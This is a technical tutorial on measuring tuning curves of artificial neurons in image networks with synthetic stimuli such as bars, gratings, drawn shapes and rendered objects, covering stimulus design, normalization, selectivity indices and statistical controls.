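# Measuring tuning curves of artificial neurons with synthetic stimuli

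## What a tuning curve is and why researchers measure one in a network

A tuning curve is a graph of how strongly a neuron responds as one property of a stimulus changes, such as the angle of a bar of light or the pitch of a tone. Physiologists have long drawn these graphs for neurons in the brain. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to work out what trained neural networks compute internally, now draw them for artificial neurons, using much the same procedure. They find a stimulus that excites the neuron, make versions of it that differ in only one property, record the response to each, and plot the responses.

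Nobody designs the inside of such a network. Training adjusts its many connection strengths until its outputs are good enough. AlexNet, the image classifier that demonstrated the potential of convolutional networks, has 60 million parameters (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018, *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*). Researchers therefore need experiments to find out what any one neuron responds to, even though every number that determines the answer is stored on disk.

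### What a unit computes

Each layer of a convolutional network takes in a stack of two-dimensional grids of numbers and puts out another stack. The grids are channels. In a colour image there are three of them, for red, green and blue; deeper in the network there may be hundreds. A unit is one artificial neuron, which in a convolutional network means one channel read at one image position. For the unit in channel $k$ at position $(x, y)$, the network first computes a weighted sum,

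$$z_k(x,y) = b_k + \sum_{c,i,j} w_{k,c,i,j}\; a_c(x+i,\, y+j)$$

where $a_c$ is channel $c$ of the layer below, $i$ and $j$ run over a small window (3 × 3, for example), the $w$ are the learned weights and $b_k$ is a learned constant, the bias. This sum is the pre-activation. Rectification then sets negative values to zero, and the result, $\max(0, z_k)$, is the unit's activation. The weights depend on the channel and not on the position, so all the units in one channel look for the same pattern, each in its own place.

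The receptive field is the part of the input that can affect a unit. It grows with depth, so a first-layer unit with a 3 × 3 window depends on nine pixels, while a second-layer unit with the same size window depends on a 5 × 5 patch. Barrett and colleagues note that neuroscientists also use "receptive field" more loosely, for the stimulus that gives the largest response. A better name for that is the preferred stimulus, which can only be identified among the stimuli tested.

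A unit's weights and bias can make it prefer one orientation. Suppose a unit has a 3 × 3 receptive field on a grey-scale image in which dark pixels are 0 and bright pixels are 1. Its weights are 2 in the middle column and −1 in the side columns, and its bias is −1. A bright vertical bar down the middle gives a pre-activation of 6 − 1 = 5. A single bright pixel in the centre gives 2 − 1 = 1. A horizontal bar across the middle gives (−1 + 2 − 1) − 1 = −1, and lighting up all nine pixels also gives −1. Rectification turns both of these into 0. So the unit responds strongly to a vertical bar and weakly to a spot, but does not respond to a horizontal bar that covers the spot.

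### Where the method comes from

This is close to what Hubel and Wiesel (1959) recorded from a living cell in *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*. They placed an electrode in the visual cortex of an anaesthetized cat, shone small spots of light on the retina, and marked where light increased the cell's firing (excitatory regions) and where it suppressed it (inhibitory regions). In many cells, the map showed a long narrow strip of one type with strips of the other type along its sides. For one cell with an excitatory centre, they then rotated a slit of light, 1° wide and 8° long, about the middle of the receptive field. The cell responded strongly to the vertical slit, less as the slit turned away from vertical, and not at all to the horizontal slit, although a spot in the centre alone evoked a weak response. They explained this the same way as in the invented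 example. Excitation from a vertical slit adds up along the strip and the slit avoids the inhibitory flanks, while a horizontal slit covers little of the strip and much of the flanks. They studied forty-five cells thoroughly, spending between 2 and 9 hours on each.

Later physiologists often replaced the slit with a grating, a pattern of parallel stripes whose orientation and spatial frequency (the number of stripes per degree of visual angle) are convenient to vary. Bars and gratings suit the early stages of vision. Barrett and colleagues describe neurons further along the pathway as having larger receptive fields, more complex preferences and more tolerance for changes in appearance. For such neurons, the experimenter needs a family of shapes rather than a single rotating bar.

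### The curve and its parts

Let $s(\theta, \varphi)$ be a recipe for drawing a stimulus, where $\theta$ is the property of interest and $\varphi$ stands for everything else: position, size, contrast, colour. Let $f$ be the unit's activation as a function of the whole input. The tuning curve is

$$r(\theta) = f\big(s(\theta, \varphi_0)\big)$$

with the other properties fixed at $\varphi_0$, or else the average of $f(s(\theta, \varphi))$ over some range of $\varphi$. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, define the curve as the expected response given $\theta$. For a brain the expectation has to cover noise, because the same stimulus gives a different response on every trial. A network with no random component in its computation has no such noise, so any averaging is over properties of the stimulus.

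Many curves for orientation are roughly bell-shaped, and the usual description is

$$r(\theta) = r_0 + A\, e^{-(\theta - \theta_0)^2 / 2\sigma^2}$$

The peak is at $\theta_0$ and rises $A$ above the baseline $r_0$. The width is $\sigma$, though physiologists tend to report the half-width at half-height, which is about $1.18\,\sigma$. "Baseline" can mean either the response to a blank stimulus or the floor of the fitted curve. Ayzenshtat, Jackson and Yuste (2016), in *Orientation Tuning Depends on Spatial Frequency in Mouse Visual Cortex*, used the floor, which they took as the mean of the four lowest points.

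Some stimuli push a response below the blank level, and this part of the curve is easy to miss. The cells that Hubel and Wiesel recorded fired between about 0.1 and 10 times a second with no change in the light, often too slowly for any suppression to show, so the researchers had to excite a cell first and then suppress the extra firing. In a network, rectification hides suppression. In the invented unit, a blank image gives a pre-activation of −1 and a vertical bar over one flank gives −4, but both activations are 0. Plotting the pre-activation instead is an easy way to show the difference.

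Selectivity is how much a unit's response differs between stimuli, so a steep curve indicates selectivity for the property on the horizontal axis. A flat curve suggests invariance, which can mean either that the response stays the same when a property changes or that the unit's ranking of stimuli stays the same while its responses shrink or grow. For example, if a unit responds half as strongly to every shape when the shapes are small, but still prefers the same shape, its ranking is invariant to size but its response is not. Any claim of invariance has to specify which kind the experimenter measured.

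Equivariance is a property of groups of units. The units in an equivariant family detect transformed copies of one pattern, such as the same curve at different orientations, so rotating the stimulus moves the response from one unit to another. The units of a single channel form such a family for position because they share their weights. The response of a unit at one position can therefore drop sharply when the pattern shifts, even though the channel as a whole detects the pattern at almost any position.

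An experiment by Ayzenshtat and colleagues shows how much the choice of $\varphi_0$ matters. They showed mice gratings drifting in 12 directions at four or five spatial frequencies, repeated each stimulus 5 to 10 times, and averaged the responses. When they moved from a cell's preferred spatial frequency to a lower one, its preferred orientation shifted by 22.9° on average, and when they moved to a higher one, it shifted by 18.5°. These are averages of absolute shifts, which noise alone would push above zero, so the exact sizes may be inflated. But the signed shift also changed steadily in one direction from low frequency to high, which noise would not produce. Saying that a cell prefers 40° is therefore incomplete without the spatial frequency at which that preference was measured.

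### What an optimized image leaves out

A widely used alternative to the tuning curve is a picture of what excites the unit most. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, proposed to compute one by solving

$$x^* = \arg\max_{\|x\| = \rho} f(x)$$

that is, by finding the input of fixed overall magnitude $\rho$ that gives the largest activation. (They maximized the unit's total input, the pre-activation.) Without the constraint, turning up the contrast would often be enough to raise the score. The search starts from random pixels. At each step the program computes the gradient, which gives for every pixel the direction of change that would raise the activation, moves all the pixels a little that way, rescales the image to the fixed magnitude, and repeats until the activation stops rising. The technique goes by the names activation maximization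 and feature visualization, and its product is an optimized image.

On large image classifiers, the plain version of this search produces noisy, high-frequency, unrecognizable patterns. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) suppressed these patterns partly by shifting, rotating and rescaling the image slightly at each of 2,560 steps, which favours patterns that still excite the unit after small changes. The images they obtained from GoogLeNet (also known as InceptionV1) are often very clear.

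Still, an optimized image is a single input with a single response. It may suggest $\theta_0$ in the bell-shaped formula, but it does not give $\sigma$ or $r_0$. A unit that tolerates 5° of rotation and a unit that tolerates 50° could have the same optimized image. The image may not even lie on the tuning curve, because the search covers every possible input and the curve covers only one family of stimuli. Erhan and colleagues offered the maximum only as a good "first-order representation" of a unit. Most of their nine random starts led to roughly the same pattern on 28 × 28 digits and 12 × 12 patches of photographs, but on 20 × 20 patches the search did not settle on a single pattern.

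A single optimized image can mislead, as it does for one unit in GoogLeNet. The image shows eyes and downward-curving edges, so a viewer would guess that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. Olah and colleagues then optimized several images at once, with a term that rewards them for differing from each other. Some of these had no eyes and one had edges curving upward, but all showed fur. They checked this against dataset examples, which are natural images, usually from the training set, chosen by how strongly they activate the unit. The examples supported the fur reading, and one was a spoon with a similar colour and texture. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. Units that respond to several unrelated kinds of stimulus are called polysemantic.

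Researchers can pick dataset examples from the whole range of activations, including weak ones, but properties in photographs are correlated. A dog's head has both eyes and fur, for example, so it is hard to separate their effects using photographs of dogs. With synthetic stimuli, the experimenter can set each property independently and cover the slope of the response as well as its peak. However, the experimenter has to decide in advance which properties to vary.

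### What changes in a network, and what does not

Neurons are easier to study in an artificial network than in an animal, where recordings are sparse, noisy and drift over time. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) notes that researchers can record every neuron's response to as many stimuli as they like, without noise or fatigue, and can return to exactly the same neurons later. Shared weights also reduce the number of distinct neurons to study. The essay counts about 1,000 in the early vision layers of InceptionV1, compared with roughly 150 million neurons in the first visual area of the human cortex. Barrett and colleagues add that the weights and full training history are known, that gradients are usually available, and that researchers can silence any unit and observe the effect.

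A deterministic network gives the same output every time for the same image, so repeating a stimulus, as physiologists do, doesn't measure reliability. Researchers have to vary the stimuli instead, by redrawing the bar at another position or contrast. They can also inspect the network's weights and check a tuning curve against the connections that produce it, which is one reason to run the experiment even if they are mainly interested in brains. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, argues that neuroscientists have little empirical evidence that their standard analysis tools quickly find what they are meant to find, and that artificial networks are a suitable place to test them.

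The experimenter still chooses the stimuli, which is the oldest limitation of the method. Hubel and Wiesel found cells that did not respond to stationary spots and fired only when the light moved. Anyone who had tested those cells with stationary spots alone would have recorded a flat line and might have concluded that the cells had no visual function. A flat curve in a network is similarly ambiguous, because the unit may not respond to the property, or the stimuli may never have activated the unit. Even unlimited trials do not help if they all use the wrong family of stimuli, and as the essay observes, nobody has a list of the functions a neuron might plausibly perform. Kriegeskorte and Wei raise a related concern about treating the curve as a mechanism. The curve describes how the response depends on one variable and leaves out the context and the rest of the network.

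### Four claims inside "this unit detects curves"

The statement that a unit detects something combines several claims, and evidence for one may not support the others. Researchers studying curve-detecting units in InceptionV1 distinguished four of these claims, which they called causality, generality, purity and family. The distinctions apply equally well to detectors of edges, tones or faces.

Causality is the claim that the curve itself drives the unit, rather than something that tends to accompany curves. Many of the photographs that most excite one of these units show clocks, so someone who saw only the photographs might well call it a clock detector. If the unit still fires for a bare arc on a plain background, that is evidence against the clock interpretation.

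Generality means that the unit responds to many kinds of curves, over a wide range of radii and largely regardless of colour, brightness and texture. Synthetic stimuli are best suited to testing this kind of invariance, because researchers can vary each property separately across a range of values.

The researchers used "purity" to mean that the unit has no meaningful second function, or in other words that it is not polysemantic. Tuning curves are weak evidence of purity. The GoogLeNet unit that responds to cats, foxes and cars might have a tidy curve for rotated cats' faces, but the curve would not show that the unit also responds to cars. Testing purity requires stimuli from outside the family used to measure the curve, which in practice means a broad sample of natural images.

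The claim that the curve units together cover every orientation is about the whole family, so testing it requires a tuning curve for each unit, measured on the same stimuli. Ten well-shaped tuning curves can still leave a gap between two neighbouring peaks, which no single unit's curve would reveal.

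## Designing the stimuli and checking that they drive the unit

A sweep begins with a guess about what the unit responds to, usually based on optimized images and dataset examples. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) used both to study fifteen units in an early layer of InceptionV1. The optimized images all had a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other. Many dataset examples showed an object in sharp focus, such as the lattice of a microphone, against a blurred background, so the units might have been detecting object boundaries. But they also fired at changes of texture where there was no boundary. This left the guess that the units respond to a change from fine to coarse detail in a particular direction.

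The guess determines which property to vary first. Here it was orientation, because the optimized images for different units pointed in different directions. The researchers then had to decide how much finer one side of the stimulus should be than the other. They made this ratio a second property instead of fixing it, partly to see whether the orientation result was robust. In general, a sensible second property is one whose value the experimenter would otherwise have to pick arbitrarily.

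For every remaining property, the experimenter either fixes a value or averages over several. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026), which used gratings to probe models of mouse visual cortex, did both. For orientation curves, the researchers averaged over spatial frequency and phase (where the stripes fall). For contrast curves, they fixed orientation and spatial frequency at each unit's preferred values. Fixing a property at its preferred value keeps responses high, but different units then receive different stimuli. Averaging keeps the stimuli the same for all units, but it can flatten an orientation curve if the unit's preferred orientation changes with spatial frequency, a shift that Ayzenshtat and colleagues found in living mice.

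### Where the stimuli come from

Drawing the stimuli from scratch gives the most control, because the experimenter sets the exact value of every property. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, tested AlexNet with 51 simple closed shapes that physiologists had used on V4, an area midway along the monkey's visual pathway. With up to eight rotations of each shape, the set came to 362 images. Drawn stimuli can be even simpler, such as the plain fields of colour in *Understanding deep features with computer-generated imagery* (2015). The drawback is that they are less realistic. AlexNet was trained on photographs, and a unit that depends on texture or colour may hardly respond to a white shape on black.

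Altering photographs is an easier way to start but gives less control over the stimulus. A dataset example already excites the unit, so rotating it gives a first orientation curve with little work, and the researchers who studied curve detectors did this before drawing any curves. But rotation also turns the shadows and the horizon, and it leaves empty corners to fill. Other changes are nearly impossible, such as altering a clock's radius and nothing else. Taking new photographs doesn't solve this. *MAPS* (Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues, 2026) compares existing test sets and classes the factors in ObjectNet, a collection of photographs with varied viewpoints and backgrounds, as entangled, because nobody can vary one and hold the others fixed.

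Rendered 3D objects let the experimenter change the viewpoint properly. Galella and colleagues collected 2,618 object models in 560 ImageNet categories and built a rendering program with nine controls: the background's hue and saturation; the camera's azimuth, elevation, distance and roll; and the light's azimuth, elevation and power. Simple scenes are sometimes preferable to more realistic ones. *On Geometric Understanding and Learned Priors in Feed-forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2025) uses simple scenes because ambiguity in complex ones could bias its analysis of the model's internals. Separate controls can also have overlapping effects on the image. For example, moving the camera away makes the object smaller in the image, so a tuning curve for distance partly reflects the unit's response to size.

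The fourth source is a generative model, a network $G$ that turns a list of numbers $z$ into an image. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, searched for the list $z^*$ that most excited a neuron in a monkey's visual cortex, then moved away from it along a direction $v$ and recorded

$$r(\alpha) = f\big(G(z^* + \alpha v)\big)$$

This also works for artificial units. The stimuli are detailed and, if the search succeeded, start from something the neuron responds to. When the search stopped short of a peak, the tuning curves were more often ramp-shaped than bell-shaped. The weakness is that $v$ has no predefined meaning. In BigGAN, the generator used for these sweeps, some directions tend to change the object's category and others its pose or size, so the experimenter has to work out afterwards what the horizontal axis represents.

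Realism is also a poor guide to how well the images will drive a unit. Wang and Ponce compared BigGAN with DeePSim, which makes texture-like images. BigGAN's images were much closer to ImageNet photographs, with a distance of about 10 on a standard measure, compared with about 197 for DeePSim's. But searches with DeePSim reached higher activations in every layer of the convolutional networks they tested. DeePSim is more flexible and could reproduce arbitrary photographs more faithfully, whereas BigGAN tended to turn whatever it was given into an object.

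A generator may also leak one property into another. In *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, Sarkar (2026) built a deliberately faulty generator in which a "rough" style enlarged the object by 30% and a "sketchy" style shrank it by 21%. He measured how strongly a model's errors depended on each property with the F-statistic, which compares the variation between groups of images with the variation within them. Compared with a clean generator, the F-statistic rose from 2.4 to 7.1 for style and fell from 11.4 to 3.6 for size. It also fell from 8.7 to 4.6 for shape, although nothing had leaked into shape, so such changes are at best a rough sign of leakage. Measuring the images directly, for example by counting the pixels the object covers at each setting, would be a more reliable check. This check matters most for diffusion models, the current standard for generating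 images, which Sarkar describes as more realistic but worse at keeping properties separate.

### Choices that can spoil a curve

**Size.** If a stimulus is larger than the receptive field, at least part of its outline falls outside it. In AlexNet, the receptive field of a unit in the first convolutional layer (Conv1) is 11 × 11 pixels. The next step takes the maximum over three neighbouring units spaced 4 pixels apart, so its output covers 11 + 2 × 4 = 19 pixels. A Conv2 unit combines five of these outputs, spaced 8 pixels apart, and so covers 19 + 4 × 8 = 51 pixels. Pospisil and colleagues made their largest shape 32 pixels across, which fits inside the receptive field of every layer from Conv2 upwards and leaves room to move it. They left out Conv1 because shapes small enough to fit there would have had corrupted outlines.

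The calculated receptive field is an upper limit, since weights near its margin may be close to zero. The same team therefore also measured the field by sliding the shapes across the image and noting where any of them produced a different response from a blank background. Stimuli much smaller than the receptive field can fail to excite a cell, so physiologists scaled the V4 shapes to each neuron's field.

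If the centre of a shape lies 5 pixels from the point about which the program rotates it, a full turn carries the centre around a circle 10 pixels wide, so the orientation curve includes an effect of position. For irregular shapes, the centre must be defined, and Pospisil and colleagues used the centroid of the points along the outline.

**Contrast polarity.** The invented unit from the first section has a pre-activation of 5 for a bright vertical bar on black. For a dark bar on white, its pre-activation is −6 − 1 = −7, so its activation is 0. An experimenter who drew only dark bars would conclude that the unit doesn't respond to bars. The AlexNet shapes were all white on black, and Pospisil and colleagues assume that black shapes on white would have revealed more units that prefer dark regions. Testing both polarities only doubles the number of images.

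Stimuli can be lighter or darker than a mid-grey background, but only lighter than a black one. In either case, the data should include the unit's response to the background alone as a baseline. Pasting a grating or rotated photograph onto a plain background also creates a border, and a unit tuned to edges may respond more to the border than to the contents. Filling the whole image with the grating or gradually fading out the edges of the patch avoids this.

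**Antialiasing.** If a program draws a thin line by turning whole pixels on or off, rotating the line changes its brightness and fine texture as well as its orientation. A vertical line 100 pixels long and one pixel wide lights 100 pixels. The same line at 45° lights about 71, because it crosses only 71 rows, and it has a staircase edge. Antialiasing removes most of this difference by giving partly covered pixels an intermediate grey. The formula used to generate a stimulus can also introduce artefacts. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* notes that one of its textures was not exactly the same at every rotation because the researchers had built it from cosine waves at right angles.

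**Step size.** If a tuning curve's half-width at half its height is 15°, steps of 10° put about three points on the upper half of the peak, which is barely enough to fit a bell shape. With a half-width of 4°, the whole upper half could fall between two points. *Beyond topography* (2025) rotated a 10° wedge through 36 positions, so that neighbouring wedges met without a gap, but even a complete set like this can miss narrow tuning. A short sweep with finer steps around the peak is worth adding, especially since barely visible changes to a drawn curve moved the responses of InceptionV1's curve detectors by several standard deviations.

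Position has a natural scale in a network because units sit at regular intervals. Pospisil and colleagues shifted their shapes two pixels at a time and found a ripple in the Conv4 results that repeated every eight pixels, matching the spacing of units in Conv2. Steps of eight pixels would have hidden this ripple. For size and spatial frequency, equal ratios (8, 16, 32) usually make more sense than equal differences. In a generative model, equal steps in $z$ can change the image by very different amounts, so Wang and Ponce searched along each direction for nine points at set distances from the central image, using a measure of perceptual difference.

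### How many images a grid needs

A full grid contains every combination of values, so its size is the product of the number of values for each property. For drawn curves with 36 orientations, 20 radii, 2 fills (outline or solid) and 5 colours,

$$36 \times 20 \times 2 \times 5 = 7{,}200$$

A modern network can process that many images quickly. Testing ten positions would raise the total to 72,000, and adding five backgrounds would raise it to 360,000. A grid with ten values for each of the nine controls in *MAPS* would need a billion images per object. Galella and colleagues instead rendered 5,000 images per object and used regression to estimate how much each factor mattered.

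Varying one property at a time from a single reference image requires far fewer images, only 1 + 35 + 19 + 1 + 4 = 60 in the four-property example. However, it cannot reveal interactions between properties, such as a preferred orientation that differs between small and large radii.

As a compromise, Sarkar recommends a fractional factorial design, which gives each property two values and uses a carefully chosen fraction of the combinations. Five properties have 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and his example uses 8 of them. With only eight images, the effect of each property is mixed with at least one interaction between two others, so his description of the single-property effects as unconfounded is too strong. Separating them from those interactions takes 16 images.

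Two values are also too few to trace a curve, so the design is most useful for properties that the experimenter hopes are irrelevant. Showing 36 orientations at all 32 combinations of five such properties would take 1,152 images, while using 16 of the combinations takes 576.

### The drive check

Well-made stimuli may still fail to excite the unit. Pospisil and colleagues showed their 362 shapes to AlexNet and recorded from 22,096 units, counting each channel once at the centre of the image and including the intermediate steps within each layer. Across all layers, 13% of the units did not respond to any shape, and another 7% responded to only one shape at one rotation. The first group has no tuning curve to measure, and the second group's curves would each be a single spike. These results don't show that the units ignore shape, because many of these units came just after rectification, where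 the pre-activation may still vary with shape below zero.

The team excluded units by their kurtosis, a measure of how far a few extreme values dominate a set of responses:

$$K = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{(x_i - \bar{x})^4}{\sigma^4}$$

where $x_i$ is the response to stimulus $i$, $\bar{x}$ is the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. They kept units between 2.9 and 42, the range they had observed in V4. A unit that responds to one shape out of 362 scores 360. One that responds equally to eight shapes and to nothing else scores about 43 and just misses the cut, while with nine shapes it scores 38 and stays in. The limits suit a comparison with V4, and a study with another aim would need to justify its own.

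Passing this test shows only that the shapes evoke varied responses, not that those responses are strong. To compare response strength, the team divided each unit's largest response to 50,000 natural images by its largest response to the shapes. They used the ten most V4-like units in each layer, meaning those that best matched V4 neurons in shape tuning and tolerance for shifts. The ratio averaged about 2 in Conv2 to Conv4, 4 to 5 in FC6 and FC7 (the two layers before the output), and more than 8 in FC8, where each unit stands for one category. The averages for some layers are probably too low, because the team had to leave out a few units whose largest response to any shape was negative.

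The photographs should have some advantage, since there are 50,000 of them and only 362 synthetic stimuli. So if the ratio is 2 or less, the experimenter can treat the curve as covering a good part of the unit's working range and discuss its peak and width. Two Conv4 units selective for bright circular regions even responded more strongly to a plain white disc than to any photograph. But a low ratio does not rule out a second, unrelated function.

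With a ratio of 8, the largest response on the curve is about an eighth of what the unit can produce. That is too weak to call the unit a detector of the shape, or to assume that its tuning width and invariance would be the same when it responds strongly. The curve may still describe a real preference. For example, the FC8 unit for red wolves responded most to shapes with upward points, which is plausible because red wolves have pointed ears. Pospisil and colleagues suggest that shape is one of several properties that excite such units, along with texture and colour. The next experiment would add texture and colour to the drawings, or start from a dataset image that strongly excites the unit and alter its outline.

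The ratio depends on where zero lies and becomes meaningless when the best synthetic response is close to zero or negative. Reporting how the best synthetic response ranks among the responses to natural images avoids this problem.

A unit may also respond weakly because of how the stimulus was rendered. For each object, Galella and colleagues first searched for a setting of the nine controls at which a standard classifier named it correctly. Three classifiers failed on the same five objects, mostly long ones such as a bullet train and a chain, which covered very few pixels even at the closest camera distance allowed. When the team moved the camera closer, one of the classifiers recognized all five.

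### What to report

"Unit 113 in AlexNet" is not enough for someone else to find the unit, since copies of a network differ in their weights and in how the software orders the channels. Pospisil and colleagues gave the layer and an index, counting from zero in the order used by their software. To repeat a sweep, other researchers need:

- the network, the source of its weights, the layer, the channel index and the image position, and whether the values are activations or pre-activations;
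- the input size, pixel range and any preprocessing;
- the drawing code or the image files, with stimulus size, line width, centring rule, colours, background and antialiasing;
- every value tested for each property, and which other properties the experimenter fixed or averaged over;
- the receptive field, both calculated and measured, and the response to the blank background;
- the number of units tested, silent and excluded, with the rule for exclusion;
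- the best synthetic response beside the best natural one, with the number of images behind each.

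## Turning responses into a curve and choosing the controls

After the network processes the images, the experimenter has a list of responses for each unit. Turning that list into a tuning curve requires several choices, and these can determine whether the unit looks sharply tuned or flat.

### Before or after rectification

The activation is the number that the next layer receives, so it is the natural choice for claims about what a unit passes on. The pre-activation keeps the suppression that rectification hides, and its curve can have a very different width. Suppose a unit's pre-activation for a bar at angle $\theta$ is

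$$z(\theta) = 10\cos\big(2(\theta - 90^\circ)\big) - 5$$

The pre-activation ranges from −15 to 5 and crosses the middle of that range 45° from the peak. The activation ranges from 0 to 5 and falls to 2.5 at 21° from the peak. The negative bias leaves only the top of the curve above zero, so rectification narrows the unit's half-width from 45° to 21°.

The order of rectifying and averaging matters too. If the pre-activation is 4 for one grating and −4 for the same grating with its light and dark stripes swapped, averaging and then rectifying gives 0, while rectifying and then averaging gives 2. To get the average activation, an experimenter has to rectify each response before averaging.

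### A common scale for different units

Raw activations have no natural unit of measurement. If someone multiplies a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divides its outgoing weights by 10, its activation becomes ten times larger and the network's output stays exactly the same. An activation of 30 therefore means little by itself. The usual remedy is to divide by the standard deviation of the unit's activation over a large sample of natural images:

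$$\tilde r(\theta) = \frac{r(\theta)}{\sigma_{\text{nat}}}$$

Dividing a unit's response by a measure of its ordinary variation cancels the arbitrary scale factor and shows how large the response is relative to that variation. Some researchers also subtract the mean activation, but dividing alone has the advantage that zero still means the unit is inactive.

Measuring responses in standard deviations favours units that rarely fire. A unit that outputs 10 for one photograph in a hundred and 0 for the rest has a standard deviation of about 1, so an output of 10 counts as 10 standard deviations. For a unit that outputs 10 for half of all photographs and 0 for the rest, the same output counts as only 2. Dividing each curve by its own peak is a common alternative and is fine for comparing shapes, but it makes a unit that barely responds look as responsive as one that responds strongly.

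### Peak, width and selectivity

The preferred value is the tested value with the largest average response. The half-width at half-height is the distance from the peak to the point where the response has fallen halfway to the baseline, averaged over the two sides if they differ. When the tested values are widely spaced, fitting a bell curve gives a better estimate of the width.

In *Orientation Tuning, But Not Direction Selectivity, Is Invariant to Temporal Frequency*, Moore, Alitto and Usrey (2005) measured the tuning of 32 cells in the visual cortex of ferrets, using stripes that drifted at different rates. The half-width averaged 24.9° at each cell's preferred rate and between 20.4° and 24.2° at four other rates, and these differences were not significant. But a curve can change even when its width doesn't, since many cells became less selective for the direction of drift at the other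 rates and a few reversed their preference.

For properties that run in a circle, such as angle, a widely used measure of selectivity is the vector-sum index:

$$L = \frac{\left|\sum_\theta r(\theta)\, e^{i\theta}\right|}{\sum_\theta r(\theta)}$$

Here $e^{i\theta}$ stands for an arrow of length 1 pointing in direction $\theta$, and the response at $\theta$ multiplies its length. The numerator is the length of the single arrow you get by adding all the scaled arrows tip to tail, and the denominator is the sum of their individual lengths. $L$ is 1 if the unit responds at only one angle and 0 if the arrows cancel.

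Suppose a unit gives these responses:

| Angle | 0° | 45° | 90° | 135° | 180° | 225° | 270° | 315° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response | 2 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The peak is at 90°. The response falls to half its height at 45° and 135°, so the half-width is 45°. In the vector sum, the arrows for 0° and 180° cancel, as do the sideways parts of the arrows for 45° and 135°. The remaining vector points towards 90° and has length 20 + 2 × 10 × 0.707 ≈ 34.1. The responses add up to 44, so $L$ ≈ 34.1 / 44 ≈ 0.78.

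Suppose another unit responds with 20 at both 90° and 270° and with 0 everywhere else. Its two arrows cancel and $L$ is 0, although the unit is sharply tuned. Some curve detectors have a second response on the opposite side, so the index should always appear next to the curve.

Bars and gratings look the same after half a turn, so the formula doubles their angles, using $e^{2i\theta}$, and the preferred orientation is half the angle of the resulting arrow. Without doubling, equal responses to bars at 10° and 170°, which are only 20° apart, would average to 90°. The doubled angles are 20° and 340°, which correctly average to 0°. For a stimulus that looks different after half a turn, such as an arc, doubling would be a mistake and would lower the index in the table's example from 0.78 to 16 / 44 ≈ 0.36.

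The index also depends on the baseline. Adding 10 to all eight responses leaves the numerator unchanged, because equal arrows around a full circle cancel, but raises the denominator to 124 and lowers $L$ to 0.28. This dependence is often desirable. Ayzenshtat and colleagues used the doubled-angle version partly because it reflects both the width of the curve and the depth of its modulation. Subtracting the lowest response before computing the index removes the effect of modulation depth, so a unit whose responses run from 100 to 120 can score the same as one whose responses run from 0 to 20.

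### A grating protocol in full

A digital twin is a network trained to predict how an animal's neurons respond to what the animal sees. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* trained twins with eight image encoders on recordings from three freely moving mice, three times per encoder. Each encoder turns a video frame into 108 numbers, and the paper treats each number as a unit.

The encoders received 2,048 still gratings at full contrast, covering every combination of 16 orientations, 16 phases and 8 spatial frequencies. Further gratings at eight contrast levels from 0 to 1 tested the response to contrast. Orientation was measured first because the later curves use the preferences found in the earlier ones.

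| Curve | Averaged over | Fixed at the unit's preferred value | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation | Phase, spatial frequency | Nothing | Vector-sum index, angle doubled |
| Spatial frequency | Phase | Orientation | Peak of a fitted curve |
| Phase | Nothing | Orientation, spatial frequency | F1/F0 |
| Contrast | Phase | Orientation, spatial frequency | C50 |

F1/F0 is the size of the once-per-cycle swing in the response as the stripes shift, divided by the average response. It is high for units whose response depends on where the stripes fall. C50 is the contrast at which the fitted response reaches half of its full change.

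In most of the twins, the orientation index averaged about 0.30 and the preferred spatial frequency about 0.084 cycles per degree, which the paper describes as broadly compatible with values from living mice. It also tests how well a simple linear classifier could extract information from each twin. C50 correlated strongly with performance at detecting a briefly flashed target (r = 0.83). The orientation index correlated only weakly with performance at naming a grating's orientation (r = 0.31, p = 0.053), so sharper tuning did not reliably make orientation easier for the classifier to identify. These correlations come from only eight architectures.

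The researchers acknowledge that their inclusion rules were loose. They counted a unit's orientation curve as measurable if its range exceeded one millionth. For spatial frequency, they fitted a function with seven adjustable parameters to eight points and accepted fits that explained as little as 10% of the variance.

Averaging over phase is a bigger problem. The encoders' outputs can be negative, so the researchers subtracted the lowest point of each orientation curve before calculating the index, but they had already averaged the signed responses over phase. If a unit computes a weighted sum of pixels, its responses to opposite phases average to the same constant at every orientation, so its orientation curve is flat even if it responds strongly to vertical stripes in the right position. The twins' encoders are not linear, so their curves need not be flat, but the average still misses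 any part of the tuning that cancels across phases. For phase-sensitive cells, Moore and colleagues avoided this problem by using the size of the response's swing across phases instead of its mean.

Averaging over spatial frequency can also make a unit look much less selective than it is. Suppose a unit has a bell-shaped orientation curve with a half-width of about 18° at each of three spatial frequencies, but its peak moves from 70° to 90° to 110° as the frequency rises, similar to shifts that Ayzenshtat and colleagues found in mice. The averaged curve peaks at 90°, with a half-width of about 30° and 61% of the original height. If the preferred orientation instead jumped by 90° between two frequencies, the averaged curve would have two equal peaks and a doubled-angle index of 0.

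The full grid already contains an orientation curve for every spatial frequency, so checking whether the two properties interact requires no new images. If they don't interact, the curves have the same shape and differ only in height.

### Shuffled, untrained and held-out controls

Shuffling tests whether a unit is tuned at all. The experimenter randomly reassigns the unit's responses to the stimulus values, recalculates the index, and repeats this many times to see how often the shuffled index is at least as high as the real one. The eight responses in the table have 1,680 distinct arrangements. Only 8 of these reach an index of 0.78, and they all have the same hump, centred on a different angle in each. A random shuffle would therefore reach that index one time in 210, which is fairly convincing for one unit chosen in advance. In a layer of 37,632 units, though, about 180 would pass the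 same test by chance even if none were tuned, so the researcher should compare the number of units that pass with the number expected by chance.

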